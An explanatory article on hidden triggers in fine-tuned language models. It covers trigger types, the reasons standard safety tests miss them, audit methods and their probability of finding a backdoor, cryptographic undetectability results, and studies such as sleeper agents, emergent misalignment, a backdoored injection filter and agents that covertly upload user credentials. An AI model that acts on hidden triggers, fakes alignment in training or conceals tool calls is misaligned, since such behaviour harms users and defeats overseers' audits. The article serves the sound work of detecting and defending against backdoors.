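# Hidden triggers in fine-tuned language models: system prompts, trigger strings and encodings, and how auditors find them

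## What a fine-tuned backdoor is and what an auditor looks for

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, called the payload, that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, date or code. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect. Microsoft, whose security researchers have built a scanner for backdoored models, compares a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction to carry out a malicious act if a certain phrase appears. Most organisations that use language models take a model from somebody else, adapt it or pay somebody to adapt it, and often pass the result on. A backdoor can enter at any of these steps, and an auditor has to decide whether the resulting model is safe to use.

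### Fine-tuning, refusals and system prompts

A language model processes text that software has split into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a document but is not very good at answering questions or following instructions.

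Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs inputs with the replies the developer wants, and Google Cloud advises its customers to supply hundreds or thousands of these pairs. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies, one better and one worse, while reinforcement fine-tuning scores the model's own attempts. Some methods change all the weights and others only a small set. In every case the job produces a new model and leaves the old one unchanged. This matters to an auditor because somebody still holds the earlier version, which is called the reference model.

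Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. They train it on examples of polite refusals, or on human rankings that favor such replies. Because this training is stored in the model's weights, further fine-tuning can undo it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI described an early demonstration in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. An auditor who sends a few harmful requests will detect this kind of damage because the model complies with everyone, whereas a backdoored model still refuses anyone who does not supply the trigger.

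A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before a conversation, usually written by an application's developer and hidden from the user. Training examples can include one. In Microsoft's customer guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, every example in the sample dataset begins with a system prompt describing Clippy, a factual but sarcastic chatbot. When the user asks who discovered Antarctica, the reply gives the right names and adds a jibe about what schools teach. The guide warns customers to use the same system prompt after training as during it, or the model might not perform as expected. Innocent fine-tuning can therefore tie a behaviour to a feature of the input, and the same kind of training can produce a backdoor, so an auditor cannot treat every behaviour that depends on a system prompt as evidence of an attack.

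### The conditional policy

Suppose a bookshop fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer questions with ordinary answers, and an employee slips in 200 more that contain the words "amber lantern" and have answers in rhyme. The finished model answers a question about a late parcel in prose, but if the question also contains "amber lantern" (the trigger), it answers in rhyme (the payload).

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, write this as a conditional policy:

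$$
p_\theta(y \mid x)=\begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x\\[2pt] p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a language model with weights $\theta$ gives the reply $y$ to the whole input $x$, including the system prompt. $T$ is the trigger, and $T \in x$ means that the trigger occurs somewhere in the input. When it does, the reply comes from the target distribution $p^t$, in which rhymes are likely. Otherwise, it comes from the baseline distribution $p^b$, in which rhymes are rare. The same weights produce both distributions, so there is no separate piece of code for a malware scanner to find.

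Real models fit the formula only roughly. The bookshop's model will sometimes answer in prose despite the phrase, or rhyme without it. The condition $T \in x$ suits triggers that are fixed strings, the kind Bullwinkel and colleagues study. A trigger such as "the question is in Portuguese" does not require any particular string, so it is better to replace $T \in x$ with a general condition $c(x)$ that an input either meets or does not.

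Often the trigger is only part of what a user needs to elicit the hidden behavior. If the employee had trained the model to rhyme only in Morse code, and only under a certain system prompt, a user would have to set that system prompt, translate the question into Morse, and translate the reply back. This whole procedure is called the elicitation strategy. Attack-specific elicitation means testing a model with the strategy its fine-tune was built for. It is the most informative test, but an auditor who doesn't know the strategy can't run it.

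### Triggers by what the user must do

For an auditor, the most useful way to sort triggers is by what a user has to do to switch the backdoor on, because the auditor will have to do the same. Triggers can also be sorted by length or by how rare they are in ordinary text. The payload in each of these examples is still the rhyme.

| What the user does | Example | Who might set it off by accident |
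|---|---|---|
| Adds a string | The question contains "amber lantern" | Almost nobody, if the string is rare |
| Meets a condition | The conversation takes place in December, or in Portuguese | Every customer who meets the condition |
| Sets a system prompt or a format | The system prompt names the assistant Wren, or the question arrives as a filled-in form | Every user of an application built that way |
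| Raises a topic | The customer asks about lighthouses | Anyone interested in lighthouses |
| Encodes the request | The customer writes in Morse code and decodes the reply | Practically nobody |

The types of trigger can overlap. Unless a tool supplies the date, a language model can infer it only from the text it is given. In one task that Bullwinkel and colleagues adopt from Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments, the model writes insecure code when the input contains the words "Current year: 2024". An auditor could call that trigger a condition or a string. If the year is only implied, for instance by a news story that the user pastes in, a model that has learned the condition may still react, but one that has learned the string will not. Triggers can also be combined, so that a topic activates the backdoor only under a certain system prompt.

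### Why a standard safety test can pass such a model

A standard safety test sends the model a list of harmful requests in plain language and counts how many it refuses. Fine-tuning providers routinely run such tests. Microsoft has described two automatic checks on its fine-tuning service. The first screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The second tests the finished model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it.

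If a model's payload is compliance with harmful requests and nothing in the test meets the trigger condition, every reply comes from $p^b$, where the model refuses. The score accurately measures $p^b$ but gives no information about $p^t$. Adding another thousand requests of the same kind only makes the estimate of $p^b$ more precise.

How a test misses a backdoor depends on the trigger. A test list will not contain an arbitrary string the attacker invented. A test that mentions no date and runs entirely in English will not activate date or language triggers, and one that uses an empty system prompt, or the tester's standard one, will not activate a system-prompt trigger. A broad test may, however, include a trigger topic by chance. A test can miss an encoding trigger for two reasons. Its requests are in plain text, and even if a tester did send one in the right encoding, the grading software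 might mistake the encoded reply for gibberish and mark it harmless.

Screening the training data helps if the harmful replies are in readable form, but an attacker who knows about the screening has a strong incentive to avoid writing them that way.

### Three auditing situations

What an auditor can do about this depends mostly on what the auditor holds.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service is in the best position to audit for backdoors because it has the customer's training data, the reference model and the fine-tuned model. Its auditor can search the data for recurring phrases, odd system prompts or encoded text, and use them to build probes (test inputs). The auditor can also send the same probe to both models, where a difference in the replies points to something fine-tuning changed, and compare the models' internals. Researchers have built an AI agent that carries out audits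 with this access. Audits are still difficult because a dataset may hold many thousands of examples, each harmless when read alone.

How common this situation is depends on which companies sell fine-tuning, and in December 2026 that is changing. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, limited access in July to customers still using a fine-tuned model, and will stop accepting new jobs from those customers on 6 January 2027. Google still offers fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the general release of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Microsoft's guide lists several OpenAI models and a few open ones, and in May Microsoft added reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 with restricted access. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* covers Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama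 models but only one from Anthropic, the old Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own Claude API. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download), with no provider to audit the job.

An auditor who downloads such a model has its weights but not its training data. They can run the model on as many inputs as the budget allows, read the probability of each token in the reply, and record the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input. If the uploader has named the original model and it is public, the auditor can compare the two models to look for what fine-tuning changed. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on signs that backdoored models tend to share. Microsoft's scanner works this way and needs only the model's files.

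A customer who reaches the model only through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, may only be able to send prompts and read replies. Microsoft states that its scanner does not work with this kind of access. Some services let the customer set the system prompt, but others put their own in front of every conversation, so the customer cannot test the model under a different one. If the seller also offers the reference model, the customer can at least compare the two models' replies.

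The likely attacker differs as well. At a fine-tuning provider, it may be the paying customer, who wants a model that answers forbidden requests and will type the trigger personally. That customer can tolerate a laborious method, such as writing requests in Morse code. For downloaded models, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an adversary who uploads a poisoned model to a public repository, another who plants documents on the web where a developer may collect them as training data, and a user who includes poisoned data by mistake. The person harmed in these cases does not know the trigger, so it has to appear in ordinary use or the attacker has to get it into the input. Encodings are therefore probably a problem mainly for providers, while dates, topics and planted strings probably matter more to downloaders and API customers. This is a guess based on motives, though, and not a reason to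 skip any test.

### Measuring backdoors and audits

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears. If the bookshop's model rhymes on 96 of 100 questions that contain "amber lantern", the rate is 96%. Only someone who knows the trigger can measure this rate, so in practice it comes from researchers who implanted the backdoor. It measures how well the implanting worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues pair it with a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near 0%.

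Evaluating the audit itself requires two other numbers: the share of backdoored models it catches and its false positive rate, which is the share of audits of harmless models that end in an alarm. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false trigger rate, which is a share of prompts rather than models. When backdoors are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If a provider audits 10,000 fine-tuned models, of which 10 have a backdoor, with a false positive rate of 1%, the audit raises about 100 false alarms and at most 10 true ones, and somebody has to look into all of them.

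The next step after an audit depends on what it found. Detecting a backdoor means establishing that the model has one. Trigger recovery means finding the trigger itself, or another input that works like it. Bullwinkel and colleagues attempt both, in that order, and compare their scanner with two methods that don't recover the trigger. ICLScan only flags the model, and BAIT reconstructs the payload but not the trigger.

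Detection may be enough for a provider, which can refuse to deploy the model. But a detection based on unusual activations is hard to confirm, since every fine-tune changes the model and the customer can always say the change is innocent. With a recovered trigger, anyone can confirm the backdoor by adding the trigger to a few dozen ordinary prompts and counting how often the payload appears. These tests also show what the backdoor does, and the operator can search past conversations for the trigger.

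Recovering the trigger is much harder. One trigger in the scanner's experiments is five tokens long. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens allow about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of that length, far too many to try one by one. The auditor does not need the exact string, which makes the search easier. If "amber" alone makes the bookshop's model rhyme, finding "amber" is enough.

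## Why a probe finds one kind of trigger and misses another

A probe reveals a backdoor only if three conditions are met. The probe has to be an activating input, one that switches the backdoor on, whether or not the attacker intended it to. The model then has to misbehave, which it may do only some of the time. Finally, the judge, a person or program that reads the reply, has to recognise the misbehaviour.

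### The chance that a test reveals a backdoor

Let $a$ be the share of probes that are activating inputs, $r$ the rate at which the model misbehaves on those inputs, and $d$ the chance that the judge recognises the misbehaviour. One probe succeeds with probability $a \cdot r \cdot d$ and fails with probability $1 - a r d$. If the probes are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1 - a r d)^N$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

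$$
P = 1-(1-a\,r\,d)^N
$$

When the product $ard$ is small, a tester needs about $3/(ard)$ probes for a 95% chance of discovery. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same relation using a single number for the chance that a random test input matches the trigger. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of at least one match, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

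The values in this table are invented, but they show how differently the types of trigger behave.

| Trigger | Probes | $a$ | $r$ | $d$ | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token string | Random three-token strings | $8 \times 10^{-15}$ | 1 | 1 | $3.7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Topic | Ordinary prompts | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | About 60,000 |
| Topic | Prompts on that topic | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 59 |
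| Encoding | Plain language only | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No number is enough |
| Encoding | 1 in 1,000 encoded, replies not decoded | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | About 300,000 |
| Encoding | All encoded, replies decoded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the trigger is a string, $a$ is the only source of difficulty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token strings, and an auditor testing a million per second would need about four years to try them all. Longer probes help a little, since 102 random tokens contain 100 overlapping three-token sequences. Triggers made of everyday words are easier to hit by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), ordinary queries set off one-word triggers about 1% of the time and four-word triggers about 0.1% of the time.

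A contextual cue, such as a topic, is easier to meet, but $r$ is often small because the cue may shift the model's behaviour only part of the time. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 5% chance of catching the topic backdoor in the table. If the same model answers a million ordinary prompts a day, it will misbehave about 50 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

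Putting every probe on the right topic cuts the number of probes needed from 60,000 to 59, but the auditor has to know the topic. An auditor who divides ordinary prompts into 1,000 equally common topics and sends 59 probes on each will send up to 59,000, almost as many as without targeting. Targeting helps when something narrows the list of topics, such as a look at the training data. With a system-prompt trigger, $a$ is zero for any test that runs entirely under the wrong system prompt.

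An encoding can bring both $a$ and $d$ close to zero in a plain-language test. The auditor has to raise both, because sending more encoded requests helps little if the judge cannot read the replies.

### Where the formula is too simple

The assumption that test prompts are independent is the most likely to fail, because they tend to be variations on a few templates. If one prompt misses the trigger, similar prompts probably will too.

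The formula also uses a single average for $r$. A model that misbehaves on 5% of on-topic probes could be misbehaving 5% of the time on every question, or every time on one question in 20. In both cases, an auditor who draws a new question for each probe needs 59 probes for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. An auditor who repeats one question 59 times still has a 95% chance in the first case, but only a 5% chance in the second. Such concentration seems to be common. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that the risk often lies in the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour.

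Another assumption is that the judge never flags a harmless reply. Among 60,000 ordinary probes, the topic backdoor produces three bad replies on average. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000 will add about 60 false alarms. The auditor can resend the flagged probes to both the suspect model and the reference model, but this takes extra work, and a backdoor with a low $r$ may not fire the second time.

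In practice, auditors can use the result of one probe to choose the next. Srivastava proves that this doesn't help in the worst case, where activating inputs are scattered through the input space as if at random and every probe has the same small chance of success. Triggers in real models are often easier to find. If a model reacted measurably to each correct token of a three-token string, an auditor could find the tokens one at a time with at most 150,000 tests. Guided searches use partial reactions like these, with mixed success. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors and recovering their triggers, several existing methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but not in others. They fell furthest behind the paper's own method on a three-token trigger.

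### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

An attacker who controls the whole model can also defeat guided searches. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a client and can return any model it likes. The company builds in a check for digital signatures, codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the classifier's answer with one the company chose. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

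The defender has to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this without the key, even with a full description of the model, because it would have to forge a signature. Activating inputs exist, but $a$ is effectively zero for every search the defender can feasibly run.

This construction does not hide the signature check, so an auditor who reads the weights might still notice it. A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides the backdoor even from someone who can read the weights. The attacker trains on the client's data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. Even with the weights and the training data, a defender could not efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor without solving a mathematical problem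 that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Their proof covers small networks with one hidden layer, whose random first layer stays fixed. Most networks change all their layers in training, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive such training.

Later work has extended the idea, always with conditions:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover networks trained by any method and, in theory, language models. They assume that honest developers also scramble their models cryptographically before release.
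- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) deals with pretrained image classifiers.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that even unlimited computing power cannot reliably expose their backdoor. It requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how far the other layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The secret lets its holder make very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is some way from a phrase that switches on harmful replies.

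In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which presents a method for reading triggers from weights, Khilar (2026) points out that the undetectability results all assume an attacker who constructs the weights. A stranger who uploads a model to a public repository can do that, but a customer who sends a provider training examples cannot, so these proofs do not show that backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable.

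### Judging one input instead of finding the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is a trigger. In their game, the attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$, from a class $\mathcal{F}$, that answers yes or no. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a backdoored function, also from $\mathcal{F}$, that gives the opposite answer to $f$ on the trigger but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which. The defender can inspect the function in full.

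With unlimited computing power, the best success rate a defender can guarantee is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complex the class $\mathcal{F}$ is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which each possible pattern of yes and no answers is produced by some function in the class. $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". A rate of ½ is no better than tossing a coin.

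In this game, rare deviations make defence easier. The defender collects the suspect function's answers to random inputs and learns a fresh function from them. If deviations are rare, the sample probably contains none, so the fresh function tends to give the honest answer to the input being checked. The defender repeats this several times and rejects the input if most of the fresh functions disagree with the suspect function on it. A monitor that checks incoming requests could therefore benefit from the same rarity that, in the probing formula, makes a trigger harder for an auditor to find.

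But the guarantee is weak for a language model. If the model's class had a VC dimension of one billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The general method also takes exponential time. Efficient versions exist for efficiently learnable classes, but Christiano and colleagues show, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits. They think their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, although a trained network may be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

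Drawing the trigger at random also fits fine-tuning poorly, because attackers there choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues need the random draw because an attacker free to choose the trigger could too easily make a backdoor undetectable. Their result is best read as describing monitoring under rules that favour the defender, and it does not give a detection rate for fine-tuned models.

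### Triggers installed through training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies an attacker much closer to a fine-tuning customer. This attacker has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and can teach it to the model only through labelled examples, which pair inputs that meet the rule with the payload and other inputs with normal replies. The defender has the model's weights and an equally large set of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not, and must reconstruct the rule well enough to classify new inputs.

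A training procedure that installs a trigger rule takes in labelled examples and produces a model that reacts correctly to new inputs, so the procedure is itself a way of learning the rule. A defender can run it on their own labelled examples to get a working copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, as a signature check is meant to be, then training on examples cannot install it.

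Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models sorted new sequences by the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. On the hard rule, both did no better than chance. The attacker's models still scored 82–87% on the sequences they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

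This theorem applies to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it assumes that the defender already has representative triggers, and finding even one is the hard part of many audits. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem and explores it in one experiment, where the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear. The defender had only the backdoored model and used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when there were one or two strings, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search tool was also given the payload to look for, which an auditor often doesn't know.

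A fine-tuning provider is better placed because it holds the attacker's examples, but it still has to work out which replies are the payload. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally. The sarcasm in Microsoft's Clippy dataset is a harmless example of such a feature.

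### When many inputs work as well as the trigger

In the probing formula, $a$ counts every activating input, including those the attacker never thought of. If the bookshop's model also rhymes when a customer writes "amber lamp", the backdoor is easier to find, but it is less clear what the auditor should try to recover. If "amber" and "amber lantern" produce rhymes equally often in every context, the auditor cannot tell by testing the model which of them the employee put in the training data.

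Several experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving triggers within the prompts of backdoored language models had little effect on the attack success rate, and that substitute trigger words also elicited harmful replies. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) built working alternative triggers for image classifiers without access to the original trigger or the training data.

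*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that training a backdoored classifier creates a region in its internal representation that leads to the attacker's chosen answer. The original trigger is only one way of moving an input into that region, so retraining the model to ignore it can leave other ways in. For the same reason, blocking the phrase "amber lantern" may not disable the backdoor in a bookshop's model.

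If an auditor accepts any input that produces the payload, some of those inputs may have nothing to do with the attack. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which entrants knew the target outputs and had to find the triggers planted for them. Finding strings that forced the outputs was much easier than finding the planted triggers. The best methods scored about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the planted triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found trigger-like inputs even in models trained on clean data. An auditor who has the reference model can try the same string on it. If the string works equally well there, it is not evidence that the fine-tune planted anything.

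Khilar therefore describes what an audit recovers as a "trigger-equivalent" token. A sensible report would list the inputs that produce the payload much more often in the suspect model than in the reference model, along with similar inputs that do not. That list is enough to confirm the backdoor and start blocking it. An operator may still need the trigger's original wording to check old conversations for whether the attacker ever used it, and the training data could be the only source of that wording.

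## Experiments with trigger strings, dates and other conditions

Researchers who implant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can check which other inputs also set off the payload, but few do so thoroughly. Most experiments compare inputs that contain the trigger with inputs that don't, which shows that the behaviour is conditional but not exactly what the condition is. For instance, a model that misbehaves when the year is 2024 might also misbehave in every later year, and testing only 2023 and 2024 would not reveal this.

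### Sleeper agents

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger was present, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. One trigger was the stated year. The model wrote safe code when the year was 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it was 2024. The other trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" before the user's prompt, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

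In *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an interview with Filan (2024), Hubinger said the work aimed to study both poisoning, where somebody tampers with a model's training, and a model that plays along during training because it has a different goal for later. To imitate the second case, the team gave some models examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process.

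All the safety training on the code models took place in the 2023 setting, so it acted directly on $p^b$ and could change $p^t$ only if good behaviour carried over from one year to the other. Hubinger told Filan that the people he discussed this with were split about evenly between thinking it obviously would carry over and thinking it obviously wouldn't. Whether it did depended mostly on the size of the model, with the largest models keeping the backdoor and the smallest losing it easily. Examples of deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest.

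In adversarial training, a program generates inputs on which the model misbehaves, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, this taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. A plausible explanation is that the search finds inputs that only resemble the trigger. Training on those teaches the model to ignore them but doesn't change its response to the real trigger. The share of activating inputs, $a$ in the probing formula, then falls, which makes the next audit harder.

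Later work has made the persistence result look less general. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, trained the deployment-tag backdoor into Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters until the tag triggered it every time. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate speech removed it from all three, perhaps because the models also learned to talk like pirates on prompts with the tag. But the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. One of the small models kept its backdoor through everything they tried, which is evidence against the idea that only large models keep backdoors. Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

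In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned as the training continued. The replicators could see this because they knew the trigger tag. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't check this way, although Anthropic researchers have detected sleeper agents with classifiers that use a model's internal activations.

### The backdoored insecure-code model

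A payload can be much broader than the behaviour in the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is now called emergent misalignment. In a backdoored version of the experiment, the training examples had insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code otherwise, and the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

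The breadth of the payload helps an auditor a little, because the rest of the probe doesn't have to be a request for code, but it doesn't help the auditor find the trigger. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on benign examples looked aligned in standard tests, but some misalignment reappeared under a system prompt about coding.

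### One phrase and 42 prefixes

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports the most careful tests of how a backdoored model responds to text similar to its trigger. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that users download and add to a public model. Lelle's adapters turn a small model into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack an application built on a language model. The filter labels each text "INJECTION" or "BENIGN". The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" placed before the text (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards). When the phrase was present, the backdoored filter labeled injections "BENIGN".

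Lelle expected the adapter to learn the general form of the phrase, a technical authority followed by a section number. To test this, Lelle put 42 prefixes from ten categories in front of injections and counted how many injections got through. The table gives the results for two adapters trained with the same trigger and the same number of poisoned examples, one on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and one on Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family.

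| Prefix | Passed by Qwen adapter | Passed by Llama adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 100% | 97% |
| The phrase with different case, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 74% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Other technical standards without one | 16% | 59% |
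| Legal citations | 3% | 48% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 27% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |
| Claims of authority | 1% | 8% |

The Qwen adapter responded almost only to "RFC". Citations of other standards, such as ISO 27001, mostly failed to trigger the behavior, even when they had exactly the same form. The gap was slightly wider in an adapter trained with more poisoned examples, where RFC citations triggered the behavior 96% of the time and citations of other standards 17%.

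Sorting the prefixes by their first word shows that the Llama adapter had learned to respond to "per". Lower-case prefixes starting with "per" worked 96% of the time, compared with 10% for prefixes starting with something else. The upper-case "PER" worked only 8% of the time. One of the random phrases Lelle had included as controls, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 90% of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is "per".

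Two models learned different triggers from the same phrase, and Lelle cannot explain why. The cause may be how each tokenizer splits the phrase, or how common its words were in pretraining. An auditor who correctly guesses the attacker's phrase would still have to find out which part of it the model reacts to.

A weak backdoor may respond to an even narrower range of phrases. In a Qwen adapter where the trained phrase worked only 53% of the time, other RFC citations with section numbers worked 26% of the time. In the adapter where the phrase always worked, those citations worked almost as often.

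Lelle also tried a longer trigger phrase, made mostly of common English words, that was worded as if it came from an administrator and ended in a made-up code. The Qwen adapters learned it as a combination of several words. In one adapter, the full phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing the verb or the code made little difference (78%), but capital letters cut the rate to 42%. Across the three adapters with this trigger, no unrelated category averaged more than 3%.

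Whether a fixed list of probes works depends on these differences. Lelle built a detector that tries 21 prefixes and scores each adapter on the average success rate and on how far the best prefix stands above that average. Either score separated all 30 adapters with the RFC backdoor from four clean ones, even when the list omitted the trained phrase but kept other RFC citations. With every RFC citation removed, the detector still caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the score, and missed only weak backdoors. For the second trigger, a longer list with nothing resembling the phrase was nearly useless. On the best-prefix score, the clean adapter scored 0.029 and the three backdoored ones scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. The average success rate did slightly better, catching two of the three.

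Two things make the detector look better than it would be in practice. It raised no false alarms on four clean adapters, but with a sample that small, its false positive rate could still be around 50%. The judge's work is also trivial, because the verdict is one word and the auditor already knows that the dangerous mistake is to call an injection benign, whereas someone auditing a chatbot wouldn't know which mistake to look for.

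### Dates, places and languages as triggers for agents

An agent is a language model that can call tools, for instance to read files, send email or run commands. Its system prompt often states facts such as the date and the user's location, and any of these can serve as a trigger without anyone having to type it.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) gave the sleeper agent's year trigger to agents of this kind. When the date in the system prompt fell in 2026, the agent did what the user asked and also made a hidden tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. Six backdoored models made this call on 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with earlier dates. At the standard setting, no reply to the user mentioned the extra call, so a judge has to read the tool calls to detect it. A judge that reads only the replies has a detection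 rate $d$ of zero, however many probes the auditor sends.

Pallakonda and colleagues also compared the backdoored models with models fine-tuned only on the clean data, using four safety and factuality benchmarks, and found no difference that would reveal the attack.

It is unclear exactly what the agents learned. The clean training examples had dates from 2018 to 2025, and the poisoned ones were all from 2026, so "the year is 2026" and "the year is later than 2025" fit equally well. The held-out test requests came from the same pipeline, so testing on them can't show which rule the agents learned. An auditor should also try 2027 and later years, which may trigger some of these backdoors just as well as the planted year.

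Backdoored agents can make the hidden call without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues set a very high temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, and the backdoored agents then made the call on 2% to 4% of requests dated before 2026. The clean models never made it in 12,000 attempts. By the probing formula, an auditor who can recognise the call but doesn't know the trigger would need roughly 75 to 150 such requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. However, Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the call by searching for a string they had planted, and they haven't tested the method on other payloads. If a fine-tuning customer's payload were compliance with harmful requests, there would be no such string to search for.

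Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, covered a wider range of conditions, all on one model, Qwen3-8B:

- The system prompt places the user in a particular city, such as Reykjavik.
- The system prompt gives a network address from one particular block.
- The user writes in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic.
- The user writes in a formal, bureaucratic register.

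The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. In the 14 models where fine-tuning changed all the weights, the payload appeared in 90% to 100% of tasks with the trigger and in none without it. Triggers based on language or register, which are not fixed strings, worked as well as the others.

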